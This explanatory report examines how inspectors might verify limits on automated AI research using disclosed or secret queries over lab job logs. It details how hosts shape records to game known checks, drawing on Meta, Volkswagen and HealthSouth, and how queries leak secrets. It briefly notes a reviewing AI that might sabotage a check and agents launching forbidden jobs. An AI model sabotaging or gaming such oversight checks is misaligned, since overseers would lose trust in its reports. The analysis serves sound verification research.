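# Disclosed and secret inspection queries: how hosts game known compliance checks and how inspectors can respond

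## Inspection queries, and what each side fears from them

An inspection query is a script or question that an inspector runs on another party's private records to learn whether that party is keeping an agreement. Such queries are part of proposals to restrict automated AI research, meaning AI research carried out by AI systems. AI labs keep detailed records of this work. A lab's job log lists every task that ran on its chips, with the start time, the size, and the person or program that launched it. Its code repository keeps successive versions of the training software. Its agent transcripts record each step of what an AI agent (a model working through a long task by itself, with tools) read, wrote and ran. A breach of the agreement would probably leave traces somewhere in these records, which also contain most of the lab's trade secrets.

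The host is the party being inspected, meaning the lab and, in an international agreement, the state behind it. The inspector checks compliance on behalf of the other parties. Here, the inspector never takes the records away, and the queries run in a sealed environment, a computing system that releases only an agreed form of output, such as a "pass" or a count. A query is disclosed if the host sees and accepts its full text before the inspection. It is secret if the host, while preparing its records, does not know the text or does not know that the inspector has selected that query for this inspection.

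Nobody was running such inspections in December 2026. The arguments for and against them rest on proposals, theory, cryptography, some experiments, and experience with older kinds of inspection, such as arms control.

### The proposals

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways governments might check that nobody is doing forbidden AI research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and presented the paper as early work. The paper builds on a draft international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, but does not address exactly which research the agreement would ban.

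Two of the 28 come close to inspection queries. The first is AI-assisted code review. An AI would screen all production and research code at labs that have declared themselves to inspectors, and possibly their experiment logs and research documents. It might output only findings that bear on compliance, for example that a piece of code implements a novel training algorithm, so that no human inspector sees the proprietary details. Scher names two difficulties. Outside inspectors would have to confirm that the right review takes place whenever it should, and the reviewing AI would have to be competent, resist manipulation and not sabotage the check.

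The other mechanism is recordkeeping with disclosure on request. The lab keeps an auditable record of meeting notes, code changes and computing workloads, and hands over selected parts when inspectors ask. Scher expects labs to accept this more readily than full-time auditors in the building, but rates its evidence as weaker. In Scher's informal ranking of the twelve mechanisms for declared labs, code review comes first and recordkeeping tenth. A query in a sealed environment roughly combines the two, since the lab keeps the records and a program reads them. Scher leaves open whether the host could read the reviewing program's instructions beforehand, which is the question behind the disagreement over disclosed and secret queries.

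Neither mechanism can check a data centre that the inspectors do not know about, and Scher considers such data centres the hardest problem. Inspection queries are meant for checking parties that have agreed to inspection.

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies also called for such tools in a July 2026 letter on automated AI development, according to the think tank IFP. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. As the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains, a company or country that slows down alone risks losing ground to the rest, so each would need a way to verify that the others were keeping to the deal. IFP considers "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies. Its own version would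 set thresholds for particular kinds of automated research and redirect resources once a lab crossed one. IFP also recommends creating a consortium to prototype verification technology and using US–China talks to prepare verification measures.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has since proposed a fairly concrete rule, a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors, as one of five principles for legislation. Anthropic, the AI company where Dario Amodei is chief executive, has voluntarily adopted a version of the limit and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing a Reuters report, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. An outsider checking even the 14-day wait would have to search records of the kind described above for research jobs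 that the new model launched too early.

### Where things stood in December 2026

Governments had agreed on very little of this. After a September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how. As reported, neither understanding limits AI research or provides for inspections.

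Six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company has since pledged to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by the end of January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. These pledges are also voluntary, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

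The closest thing to a pilot is at Anthropic. In September, Amodei committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same sort of ongoing access as employees, and called this the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable. The arrangement is modeled on banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside the institutions they oversee. By mid-October, the company had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). This shows that a leading lab will let outsiders see a good deal. It is weak evidence about inspection under a treaty, because Anthropic volunteered, was content to work with these evaluators, and faces no foreign government on the other side. The arrangement also relies on people with broad access, whereas the query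 proposals rely on scripts with narrow outputs.

Researchers are still mapping options for the international version. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, whose contributors include Chinese and Western researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) sort the approaches into oversight, proof and infrastructure. They judge that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical, mutually acceptable arrangements still need research and testing.

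### A running example

An invented case makes the problem easier to reason about. A lab produces 200,000 job records in a quarter, or about 2,200 a day. Under the agreement, no AI agent may start a training job above a set size without human sign-off. The obvious query is a short script that goes through the log and counts the records meeting four conditions:

- the job is a training job;
- its size is above the limit;
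- an agent launched it;
- the sign-off field is empty.

For an honest lab that keeps good records, the count is zero.

In the cheating case, the lab has let agents start forbidden jobs, and 2,000 of the records, or 1%, hide a violation. If those records showed an agent as the launcher and an empty sign-off field, the script would find all 2,000 in seconds. But if the launcher field names an engineer who never saw the job, or someone has relabelled the training job as an evaluation, the script counts zero violations, the same result as for the honest lab.

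To find the violation, the inspector then has to compare the records with other evidence. For example, an agent's transcript may contain the command that launched the job, or the named engineer may have been logged out at the time. Measurements that the host does not control, such as those from a device tapping the data centre's network cables, may not fit a job's label. One proven violation is a breach, so the inspector does not need to find all 2,000 hidden records. But an inspector who opened 100 records at random would expect to see only one of them, and on its face it would look like the other records. A query can therefore return a bad record without the inspector recognising it as bad.

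A host could obey the example rule, including its size limit, and still make progress with small experiments. Scher cites an estimate by Barnett that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than that of eight H100s, a standard AI chip. Choosing different queries would not fix this problem because the flaw is in the rule itself.

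### What the inspector fears

A host that has read the four-condition query above knows that the result depends only on four fields of the job log, not on the transcripts, code or login records, so it can focus its preparation on those fields. This is record shaping, which means arranging, relabelling, omitting or falsifying records so that a check passes while the forbidden conduct continues. Volkswagen did something similar in the car industry, using software that cut its diesel cars' emissions under official test conditions. Records can be shaped without false entries. For example, a lab can split one large job into several that fall just under the limit and record each one accurately. An honest host and a well-prepared cheat would both produce a clean result on a disclosed query, so that result is weaker evidence of compliance the more time the host has had with the script.

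### What the host fears

An unknown script may be a tool for espionage. A query that purports to look for unsigned jobs could also total the chip-hours spent on each training method, which would be valuable to a rival. Limiting the output only partly reduces this risk, because even a yes-or-no answer to "does this lab use method X in its largest runs?" might be worth having. Scher points out, in another context, that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and so are hard to secure. Leakage is information that a query or its answer reveals beyond whether the host complies. Scher counts security leakage among the main risks of the whole catalogue, along with political repression and surveillance overreach.

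The worry about leaks has shaped even the friendliest inspection so far. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that might speed up other developers. Anthropic let the evaluators see this material but not publish it. That arrangement works only if the host trusts the inspectors. If the inspector answers to a rival government, letting it see the material is already a leak, so the host has good reason to demand the text of every script before it runs.

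A host that wants to protect its methods asks to read the inspection scripts first, and so does a host that wants to shape its records to pass the inspection. The inspector cannot tell from the request which kind of host it is dealing with.

### Six things that can be disclosed or secret

An inspection has at least six parts, each of which the parties could disclose or keep secret separately, though people tend to argue about whether "the queries" should be secret as if that were a single choice. The figures in the table below are again invented.

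| Part of the inspection | In the running example | What the host can do if it knows in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | No large training job started by an agent without sign-off | Comply |
| The query text | The script with the four conditions | See which fields decide the result; check the script for spying |
| The pass threshold | Up to 20 unsigned jobs count as clerical error | Keep visible violations to 20 |
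| The selection of queries | Which 10 of 300 agreed scripts run this quarter | Prepare for those 10 and neglect the others |
| The timing | The day on which the scripts run | Tidy the records the night before |
| The output format | One number leaves the sealed environment | Judge how much the answer gives away |

Each of the six parts can be disclosed or secret, which gives 64 combinations. People usually argue over whether to disclose everything or keep everything secret, and neither option is attractive. A secret rule, for example, makes no sense, because nobody can obey it and no state would sign it.

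Disclosing the output format seems to carry little risk for the inspector, and it addresses much of the host's fear, which is about what information leaves the building. A cheating host learns little about which records to alter from knowing that the answer will be a single number. It would learn more from a more detailed format, such as a table of jobs by launcher, which would reveal that the inspector is looking at launchers. Deciding whether to disclose the pass threshold is harder. A host that knows about the allowance of 20 can treat it as a quota, but an honest host that does not know it cannot tell whether its ordinary rate of clerical mistakes will put it in breach.

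Arms control has long used surprise inspections. Scher cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives its members a right to short-notice inspections of any facility in any member state. But surprise probably helps less with digital records than with physical stocks. Moving drums of chemicals takes trucks and days, whereas a script can relabel 2,000 job records in seconds, so short notice is of limited use unless something prevents the host from rewriting its log.

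The distinction between query text and selection seems the most promising of the six. Suppose the host has read every script the inspector proposed, rejected those that looked like spying, and accepted the remaining 300 as a query pool, an agreed list from which only some will run in any one inspection. The host has had a chance to guard against espionage, but it still doesn't know which 10 scripts to prepare for, and preparing for all 300 may take more effort than cheating is worth. That depends on how much the scripts differ, because 300 variations on the same four fields are in effect one disclosed query. A closed pool also can't be extended to cover a suspicion that arises later. For that the inspector would want a challenge query, which comes from outside the routine set and is prompted by something specific. The host would then face unfamiliar text again, though the rule and the output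 format can still be ones it has accepted.

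## How a host can shape its records to pass a known check

The four-condition script in the running example cannot detect whether people or AI agents decide what the lab trains. It counts empty sign-off fields, and the inspector hopes that this count tracks who makes the decisions. Such measures tend to get worse once people rely on them. This is known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control. The related Campbell's law is closer to the inspector's situation: the more a number counts in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

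### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of failure that Goodhart's law covers. They write G for the regulator's true goal and M for the measure the regulator can observe, and assume the regulator accepts any case in which M reaches a threshold. In an inspection, G is compliance and M is the query result.

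The regressional variant comes from noise. If M equals G plus a random error, the cases with the highest M usually combine a high G with a lucky error. When G and the error are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, the expected value of G for a given M is half of M. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. In the running example the noise is clerical error, so a lab with zero unsigned jobs has probably been lucky as well as careful. This happens even without cheating, and an inspector can mostly deal with it by ignoring small differences.

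In the extremal variant, a measure that worked in ordinary conditions stops working when conditions change. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low above its design speed. Suppose a lab's staff used to approve 20 large jobs a day and looked at each one. If agents later send one engineer 500 requests a day, the engineer has less than a minute for each in an eight-hour shift. The sign-off field still accurately names the engineer, but the name is no longer evidence that a person considered the job carefully.

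The causal variant arises when the regulator's own action breaks the link between measure and goal. An inspector could cause this by requiring labs' software to reject any large job with an empty sign-off field. If the software accepts any name, the script will return zero at every lab from then on, whatever the labs are doing.

The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of colonial officials in India who offered a bounty for dead cobras, after which people supposedly bred cobras to collect it. Record shaping is also adversarial, but a cheating host can exploit the other three variants too, for instance by hiding violations within the allowance for clerical error.

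All four can affect a fixed script, but the adversarial one does the most damage because it allows very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple model, in which the measure is the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the law is very weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are rare but not negligible, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Record shaping can produce huge errors, such as moving a lab's count from 2,000 to zero, while clerical mistakes might move it by a handful.

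A perfect score can become a bad sign when cheating labs know the check. In an invented example, 10 of 100 labs are cheating. Clerical mistakes leave 27 of the 90 honest labs with a few unsigned jobs, and the other 63 have none. If the cheating labs have not seen the script and leave their records alone, every lab with no unsigned jobs is honest. If all 10 have seen it and shaped their records, 73 labs have no unsigned jobs and about 14% of those are cheating, compared with 10% of labs overall. The inspector should then trust a lab with a few unsigned jobs slightly more than one with none.

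### The label and the conduct

A name in a log field is several steps removed from what the agreement is about. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) describes a similar chain in algorithms that make decisions about people. A parole board cares about violent crime, but its algorithm might use a recorded number of arrests to predict re-arrest and treat re-arrest as a stand-in for violent crime, and each of these links can fail separately.

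The chain in the running example looks like this:

- the text in the sign-off field stands in for a person's approval;
- the approval stands in for a person's decision to run the job;
- the decision stands in for human control over the research, the presumed purpose of the rule.

A check on who approved the job reads a label. The four-condition script doesn't properly test even this first link, because it only checks whether the field is empty. Checking who decided to run the job requires evidence of conduct. The agent's transcript may show that the agent chose the experiment, set its size and asked for a signature at the end. The approval system may show that the engineer had the request open for four seconds, or has never refused one. An engineer who approves all 500 of 500 requests may not have decided to run any of those jobs.

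Checks on conduct are harder to script, and their results are easier to dispute. For example, an honest engineer may approve a routine job in four seconds because a colleague discussed it with the agent the day before. If the inspector reduces the evidence to one figure, such as the refusal rate, a host that knows this can shape its records to produce a passing figure, just as it can change a label.

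### Meta and the regulators' search terms

The closest documented parallel to a known inspection query involves Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta's Ad Library is a public database where anyone can search the ads on its platforms by keyword. In 2024, Japanese regulators were upset about a flood of scam ads, some with fake celebrity endorsements, and were using the library as a simple test of how well Meta dealt with them. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion to implement and could reduce the company's revenue by up to 4.8%.

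Reuters' *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) reports, citing internal documents, that Meta staff next identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads in the library. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from the platforms. A memo written within a few months recorded fewer than 100 such ads in the latest week and none in the last four days of the effort. Staff wrote that they wanted problematic content to be "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. A prominent legislator publicly praised the decline in scam ads. Japan did not impose the verification rules, though the reporting does not establish that the clean searches were the reason.

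Meta added the tactic to what staff called a "general global playbook", which it has used in markets including the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. Staff compiled long keyword lists for each country to imitate what regulators might search for. They also changed the library to show only active ads by default, which hid the ads Meta had already blocked. Any ad that appeared in a new search also went through Meta's enforcement checks again.

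Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading. He said the company had removed the ads from its systems as well as from the search results, so fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platform. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% over the past year. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater".

Stone's point holds for the ads the searches found, but whether the results misled regulators depends on the ads the searches missed. As an invented example, suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' search terms match 500 of them. If the company deletes those 500, scam ads fall by 5% on the platform but by 100% in the regulators' results. The regulators were treating the results as a sample of the whole platform, and the results stopped being a fair sample once Meta gave them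 special treatment.

Most of what Meta did therefore seems to be narrow compliance, meaning real improvement confined to what the check covers. Gaming, as Cofone and Strandburg use the term, improves the result without improving what the inspector wants to measure. Showing only active ads by default is closer to gaming because it removed no ads, although a company could reasonably defend it as giving a more current picture.

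An AI lab complies narrowly if it obtains a real human decision for every job above the size limit and lets agents do as they like below it. It games the check if it enters the name of an engineer who never saw the job. It would be unfair to treat a host that complies narrowly as a fraud, because it did what the text required. The inspector can respond by widening the check, or the parties can change the rule. To counter gaming, the inspector needs evidence that the host cannot write itself.

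Sometimes a check is narrow because the rule it applies is narrow. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Singapore's police had sent Meta 146 examples of scams. Meta's staff found that only 23% broke company policy, while the other 77% violated its spirit but not its letter. More searching would not have helped with those, since they would have passed any check that applied the policy as written.

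### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed a test whose conditions the company knew in detail. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested passenger cars on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, Volkswagen's software read steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, inputs that closely followed the federal test procedure. When the readings indicated a test, the software switched on the full pollution controls. In normal driving it cut them back, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

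The scheme began with the 2009 model year. About 500,000 cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide had the software, according to *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating* (Daly and Krisher, 2015). Researchers at West Virginia University exposed it by measuring emissions on real roads, which the EPA did not do for passenger cars. Regulators confronted Volkswagen with the findings in May 2014. The company did not admit the cheating until 16 months later, in September 2015, after the regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

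The cars were clean during the laboratory test and the measurements were accurate, so protecting the test records from alteration would not have exposed the cheating. The road test worked because it was ordinary driving, and the software could not distinguish it from any other trip.

The EPA's response left the rule public and made part of the checking secret. *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), a letter to manufacturers dated 25 September 2015, warned that the agency might add to its standard tests by testing any vehicle under conditions that drivers could reasonably meet in normal use. Another EPA official, Chris Grundler, said that the agency would not tell carmakers what the new tests were and that they "don't need to know", according to Good Morning America's *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*.

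The Volkswagen case doesn't clearly show how much secrecy adds, because the researchers caught the company by testing in realistic conditions. An announced road test might also have caught it if the software could not recognise the route or the equipment. The case is also only loosely comparable to an AI lab, because a car reacts to a test as it happens, while a job log describes the past. A lab that suspends forbidden jobs whenever inspectors are connected would be a closer match.

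### HealthSouth and the auditors' threshold

HealthSouth, a large US healthcare company, is a better match for the job log, since the fraud was in the records. The US securities regulator, the SEC, alleged in its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* that the company had overstated its earnings by at least $1.4 billion since 1999. Accounting rules require a matching entry for every increase in earnings, so staff invented assets and spread them across the books of many facilities.

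HealthSouth's staff knew that the outside auditors questioned new assets at a facility only if the assets exceeded a certain dollar amount, so they took care to keep the invented ones below it. By the third quarter of 2002 the invented assets came to about $800 million. Spread evenly over the company's more than 1,800 facilities, that would have been less than $450,000 at each. Staff varied the amounts between facilities because they realised that equal increases would look suspicious.

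The auditors sometimes asked questions, and staff gave them false records in response. When the auditors queried an addition at one facility, staff altered an invoice for a real purchase at another. When the auditors asked for lists of assets, staff made new lists that replaced the vague label on the false entries with the names of specific items that did not exist. The SEC also alleged that staff had inflated earnings through an account made up of estimates because estimates leave less of a paper trail than ordinary revenue.

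Forensic accountants later identified about $3 billion in fraudulent entries, and 15 former employees pleaded guilty to federal charges, according to opening statements in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth* (2004). One member of Congress said that the external auditor had never raised a concern about the company's accounting. The subcommittee's chairman said that a new requirement for senior officers to certify the accounts personally had reportedly led at least one finance chief to go to the Justice Department, which would suggest that an insider came forward for fear of personal liability after years of audits had failed to expose the fraud.

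The founder and chief executive, Richard Scrushy, denied wrongdoing. Accounting Today's *SEC Poised to File Civil Charges Against Scrushy* reported that a jury acquitted him on all criminal counts. He later settled the civil case for $81 million (SEC, 2007). The guilty pleas leave little doubt that staff falsified the books, but the detail about the auditors' threshold comes from the SEC's allegations.

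A review threshold is sensible because auditors cannot examine every purchase. But once the staff knew the threshold, they knew which false entries would escape review. Keeping it secret would have forced them to guess, but the auditors would still have relied on the people who wrote the false entries to provide the supporting documents.

### Are fears of gaming overstated?

Cofone and Strandburg, who are both law professors, think that people invoke gaming far too readily. They are writing about governments and companies that refuse to explain their algorithms for parole, credit, hiring or policing on the grounds that people would exploit the information. They returned to the subject in a second article. There, Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that a disclosure creates a serious risk of harmful gaming only if four conditions hold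 together:

- the measure is a loose enough stand-in for the goal to leave room for gaming;
- the disclosure concerns features that the subject can change;
- changing them costs the subject less than a better result is worth;
- the change improves the result without making the subject more deserving of it.

The article comes from the same two authors, so it develops their earlier argument and does not count as independent support for it.

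Canadian banks have been open about how they assess mortgage risk since 2008, and Cofone and Strandburg see no gaming there, because income, employment and liquid assets are hard to fake. Someone who learns that paying debts on time raises a credit score, and then pays on time, has become a better borrower. Similarly, a lab facing inspection might read the sign-off script, realise that its approval process is a mess, and fix it. An inspector who kept the script secret would lose this benefit of disclosure.

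Cofone and Strandburg consider four strategies that other scholars had identified: avoiding the places where enforcement happens, changing the behaviour that the algorithm measures, flooding the system with false alarms, and falsifying the input. They regard changed behaviour as the main threat. Falsified input matters little in their view, because a third party usually holds the data and few people can hack into a database to edit their own entry. That reasoning doesn't apply to an AI lab, which writes and stores its own job log, just as HealthSouth kept its own ledgers. An inspector should therefore worry about falsified input first.

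Their own conditions support concern about the four-condition script. A filled-in field is a loose proxy for a human decision. The host controls all four fields and can easily change them, and a false name in the log does not put a human in charge. Under the same conditions, the concern is weak in some cases. Publishing the rule itself, for example, gives the host little to exploit beyond what it needs to comply.

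Their point about complexity applies here in part. An algorithm that combines many features is hard to game because the subject has to coordinate changes to several of them. A false sign-off is similarly riskier if it also has to match transcripts, login records and outside measurements. But a lab has far more resources than a loan applicant, including AI agents that can process records in bulk, so keeping its records consistent may be easier than the argument implies.

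In the 2026 article, Cofone and Strandburg warn that decision-makers who cite gaming as a reason for secrecy may really be hiding bias, mistakes or lack of effort. An inspector who insists on secret scripts could similarly be hiding a badly written script or attempted espionage. It seems reasonable to ask the inspector to explain which part of the check the host could exploit and how, and to disclose the rest. Cofone and Strandburg also suggest showing the parts that are open to gaming to an oversight body instead of to the people affected.

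The Meta, Volkswagen and HealthSouth cases don't show how common gaming is. They became public through internal documents, an outside test and, reportedly, an insider. There may well be schemes that nobody discovered, and there are surely many disclosed checks that nobody gamed or wrote about. In all three cases, the company controlled the evidence, or the device that produced it, and had a great deal of money at stake. An AI lab under a research limit would be in much the same position.

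### What makes a check hard to game

A good check is easy for an honest host to pass and hard for a cheating one. Cofone and Strandburg take this idea from signalling theory, the branch of game theory that studies how people convey information that others cannot observe directly. An inspector learns nothing from a check that is equally easy or equally hard for everyone.

The host's incentive can be put in a short formula. Let B be what the host gains if shaping its records works, L what it loses if the inspector catches it, C the cost of the shaping, and p the probability that it works. Shaping pays if pB − (1 − p)L is greater than C, which is the same as

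p > (C + L) / (B + L).

With a gain of B = 100, a penalty of L = 300 and a shaping cost of C = 5, the host needs to be at least 76% sure of success. A host that has read the only script, and writes every field the script reads, may well be that sure. If shaping costs 60, the host needs to be 90% sure. If the penalty is only 20 and shaping costs 5, about 21% is enough, and even a fairly good check will fail to deter the host. Penalties can be that weak in practice. Internal documents described in reporting honoured by the Pulitzer Prizes show that Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, while its riskiest scam ads earned $3.5 billion every six months.

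Disclosure mainly raises p, and the size of the increase depends on the evidence the check uses. The table compares four checks for the running example. Its ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested these checks on a lab.

| Check | What it gets at | Who produces the evidence | What the host gains from knowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count empty sign-off fields | The label | The host | A great deal |
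| Measure how quickly approvers respond and how often they refuse | Traces of a decision | The host | Quite a lot |
| Compare sign-offs with agent transcripts and login records | Who decided | The host, in several separate systems | Less, because the records have to agree |
| Compare job labels with network measurements from the inspector's own device | What kind of job ran | The inspector | Little |

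No check in the table gives direct evidence of the conduct without relying on the host. The inspector's device cannot show whether a person chose to run a job, and the best evidence of that choice is in transcripts and messages that the lab keeps. So an inspector would probably want both the device and the lab's records, along with a way to stop the host from rewriting those records after hearing the question, as HealthSouth's staff did with the asset lists.

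Some distortion will remain even then, and Manheim considers some forms of it unavoidable in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020). A strict check can also move the conduct elsewhere. After Taiwan began requiring Meta to verify advertisers, scam ads decreased there, but Reuters found that Meta's systems showed the blocked ads more often to users in other countries. A lab that could no longer shape its records might similarly move the forbidden work to a partner outside the agreement.

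## What queries leak, and why a host asks to see every script

Even an honest lab has something to fear from inspection scripts, because a few small answers can add up to a trade secret.

Suppose a lab has found that one value of a setting in its training software works far better than any other, and outsiders know only that it is a whole number from 0 to 1,048,575. An inspector can find the value with twenty yes-or-no questions, starting with "Is it at least 524,288?" There are 2 to the power of 20 possible values, and each answer halves the number that remain. The inspector could also fix all twenty questions in advance by asking about each binary digit of the number.

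Totals can be as revealing as yes-or-no answers. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork gives the example of two queries to a medical database, one counting the people with the sickle cell trait and the other counting those with the trait who are not named X. Both totals are large and look harmless, but the difference between them shows whether Mr X has the trait. In a job log, an inspector might learn that 412 jobs used more than 10,000 chip-hours, and that 411 did when job 48,213 is excluded, which shows that job 48,213 used more than 10,000. A ban on questions about single jobs would not block either count. Dwork points out that encrypting the data would not help either, because the database is working correctly when it gives these answers.

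A lab can leak information this way even through a script that it has read and approved. Suppose the script counts large jobs and the inspector may choose when to run it. If the inspector runs it just before and just after a particular job enters the log, the difference between the two counts shows whether that job was large.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

A host could use a program to track queries and refuse any that would reveal too much when combined with earlier ones. Dwork reports that this is computationally infeasible in general, and that a refusal can itself reveal information.

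*Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, illustrates the problem with an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A database holds three secret numbers, and the program must not let anyone learn any of them. The questioner asks for the sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest number, and the program refuses. If the largest were 7, the program could have answered, because the questioner would not know which of the three it was. An answer would reveal a secret only if all three numbers were 5, so the questioner can infer all three from the refusal.

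Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed a way around this. Their program decides whether to refuse a query using only that query and past queries and answers, not the undisclosed data. The questioner could have worked out the decision alone, so it reveals nothing new. However, the program also refuses harmless questions. In the example, it would have to withhold the largest number whenever the sum is 15, whatever the three numbers are, because one possible answer would be revealing.

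People at a lab can also reveal information through their choice of which scripts to accept. If the lab approves nine scripts and rejects the one that tests for a particular training method, the inspector will suspect that the lab uses that method. The lab cannot ignore what it knows about its own work, but the parties could agree on grounds for rejection before anyone writes a script. For example, they could bar every script that tests for a named training method, whether or not the lab uses it.

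### Rebuilding a log from approximate counts

Dinur and Nissim showed in 2003 that making answers slightly inaccurate gives little protection against someone who can ask enough questions. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result with a table of n records, each containing one secret bit. In a job log, the bit might record whether a job used a new method. The attacker already knows the rest of the table and asks how many records in various groups have a secret bit of 1. Each answer may be wrong by up to E.

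In the simplest version, the attacker asks about every possible group and then looks for any column of ones and zeros that fits all the answers to within E. That column is wrong for at most 4E records. Suppose it has zeros for more than 2E records whose true value is one. The attacker asked about exactly that group, and no answer can be within E of both the guessed count, which is zero, and the true count, which is more than 2E. So the column has at most 2E mistakes of this kind, and the same reasoning limits mistakes in the other direction to 2E. If the answers are off by up to 5% of n, the attacker still gets at least 80% of the bits right.

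That attack takes 2 to the power of n questions, which is too many for a real log. Dinur and Nissim also found a practical attack that uses a standard optimisation method and a number of random questions roughly proportional to n. It works if the errors are well below the square root of n. For a log of 200,000 jobs, the square root is about 447, so an error of a few jobs in each count would protect very little.

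An inspector who runs ten scripts a quarter can't do this. But an AI inspector with a standing connection to the log could ask 200,000 questions in a little over two days, at one a second. Cohen and colleagues report that some of them reconstructed data in practice from Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent it. They add that a larger demonstration by the US Census Bureau in 2018 led the bureau to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census.

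### A budget for leakage

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the answers can depend on any one record. As Dwork defines it, a randomised procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in at most one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so adding or removing one job record can make an outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. One record changes a count by at most 1, so adding random noise to it from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough to guarantee this limit. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε.

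The values of ε add up across queries, even when the inspector chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. The host can therefore set a total and let the inspector decide how to divide it among queries. The table shows a total of 1 for the quarter divided equally among different numbers of counts.

| Counts in the quarter | ε for each count | Standard deviation of the noise, in jobs |
|---|---|---|
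| 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 141 |

A host can enforce such a budget without having anyone read the queries. *Differential Privacy Under Fire*, by Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, describes two systems, PINQ and Airavat, that accept queries from people the data owner does not trust. Each system works out how much of the budget a query would use and runs it only if enough remains.

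Differential privacy is a poor fit for inspections, though. With ten counts, the noise would hardly blur the difference between zero unsigned jobs and the 2,000 in the running example, but it would hide a single forbidden job, even though one is enough for a breach. It would not hide the lab's general methods, because a count that is off by 14 still reveals a technique used in 50,000 jobs. The guarantee also weakens for groups of records. For 1,000 jobs at ε = 0.1, the factor is e^100, which is no protection. Hospital patients each need protection for one record, whereas a lab's secrets are usually patterns across many. The accounting is still worth adopting because it makes someone responsible for the total across all queries.

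### Limiting the output

A cruder method is to count the different outputs that could leave the sealed environment. If there are k of them, they carry at most log₂ k bits, and an outsider's best chance of guessing any secret rises by a factor of at most k. Ten separate pass/fail answers can form 1,024 patterns, so they carry at most ten bits. A single verdict that is "pass" only if all ten checks pass has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit.

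Suppose all 1,048,576 values of the secret setting from the start of this section are equally likely at first. The chance of guessing the setting correctly is at most 1 in 524,288 after one combined verdict and at most 1 in 1,024 after ten separate answers. These limits hold for any script, even one the inspector wrote to steal the setting and the host has never seen. The four-condition script, which the host has read and accepted, returns a number from 0 to 200,000, which can carry about 17.6 bits. Agreeing on a script does not by itself limit what leaks, because an agreed script could still print the whole log.

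The number of runs counts as well, since a daily verdict amounts to up to 365 bits a year.

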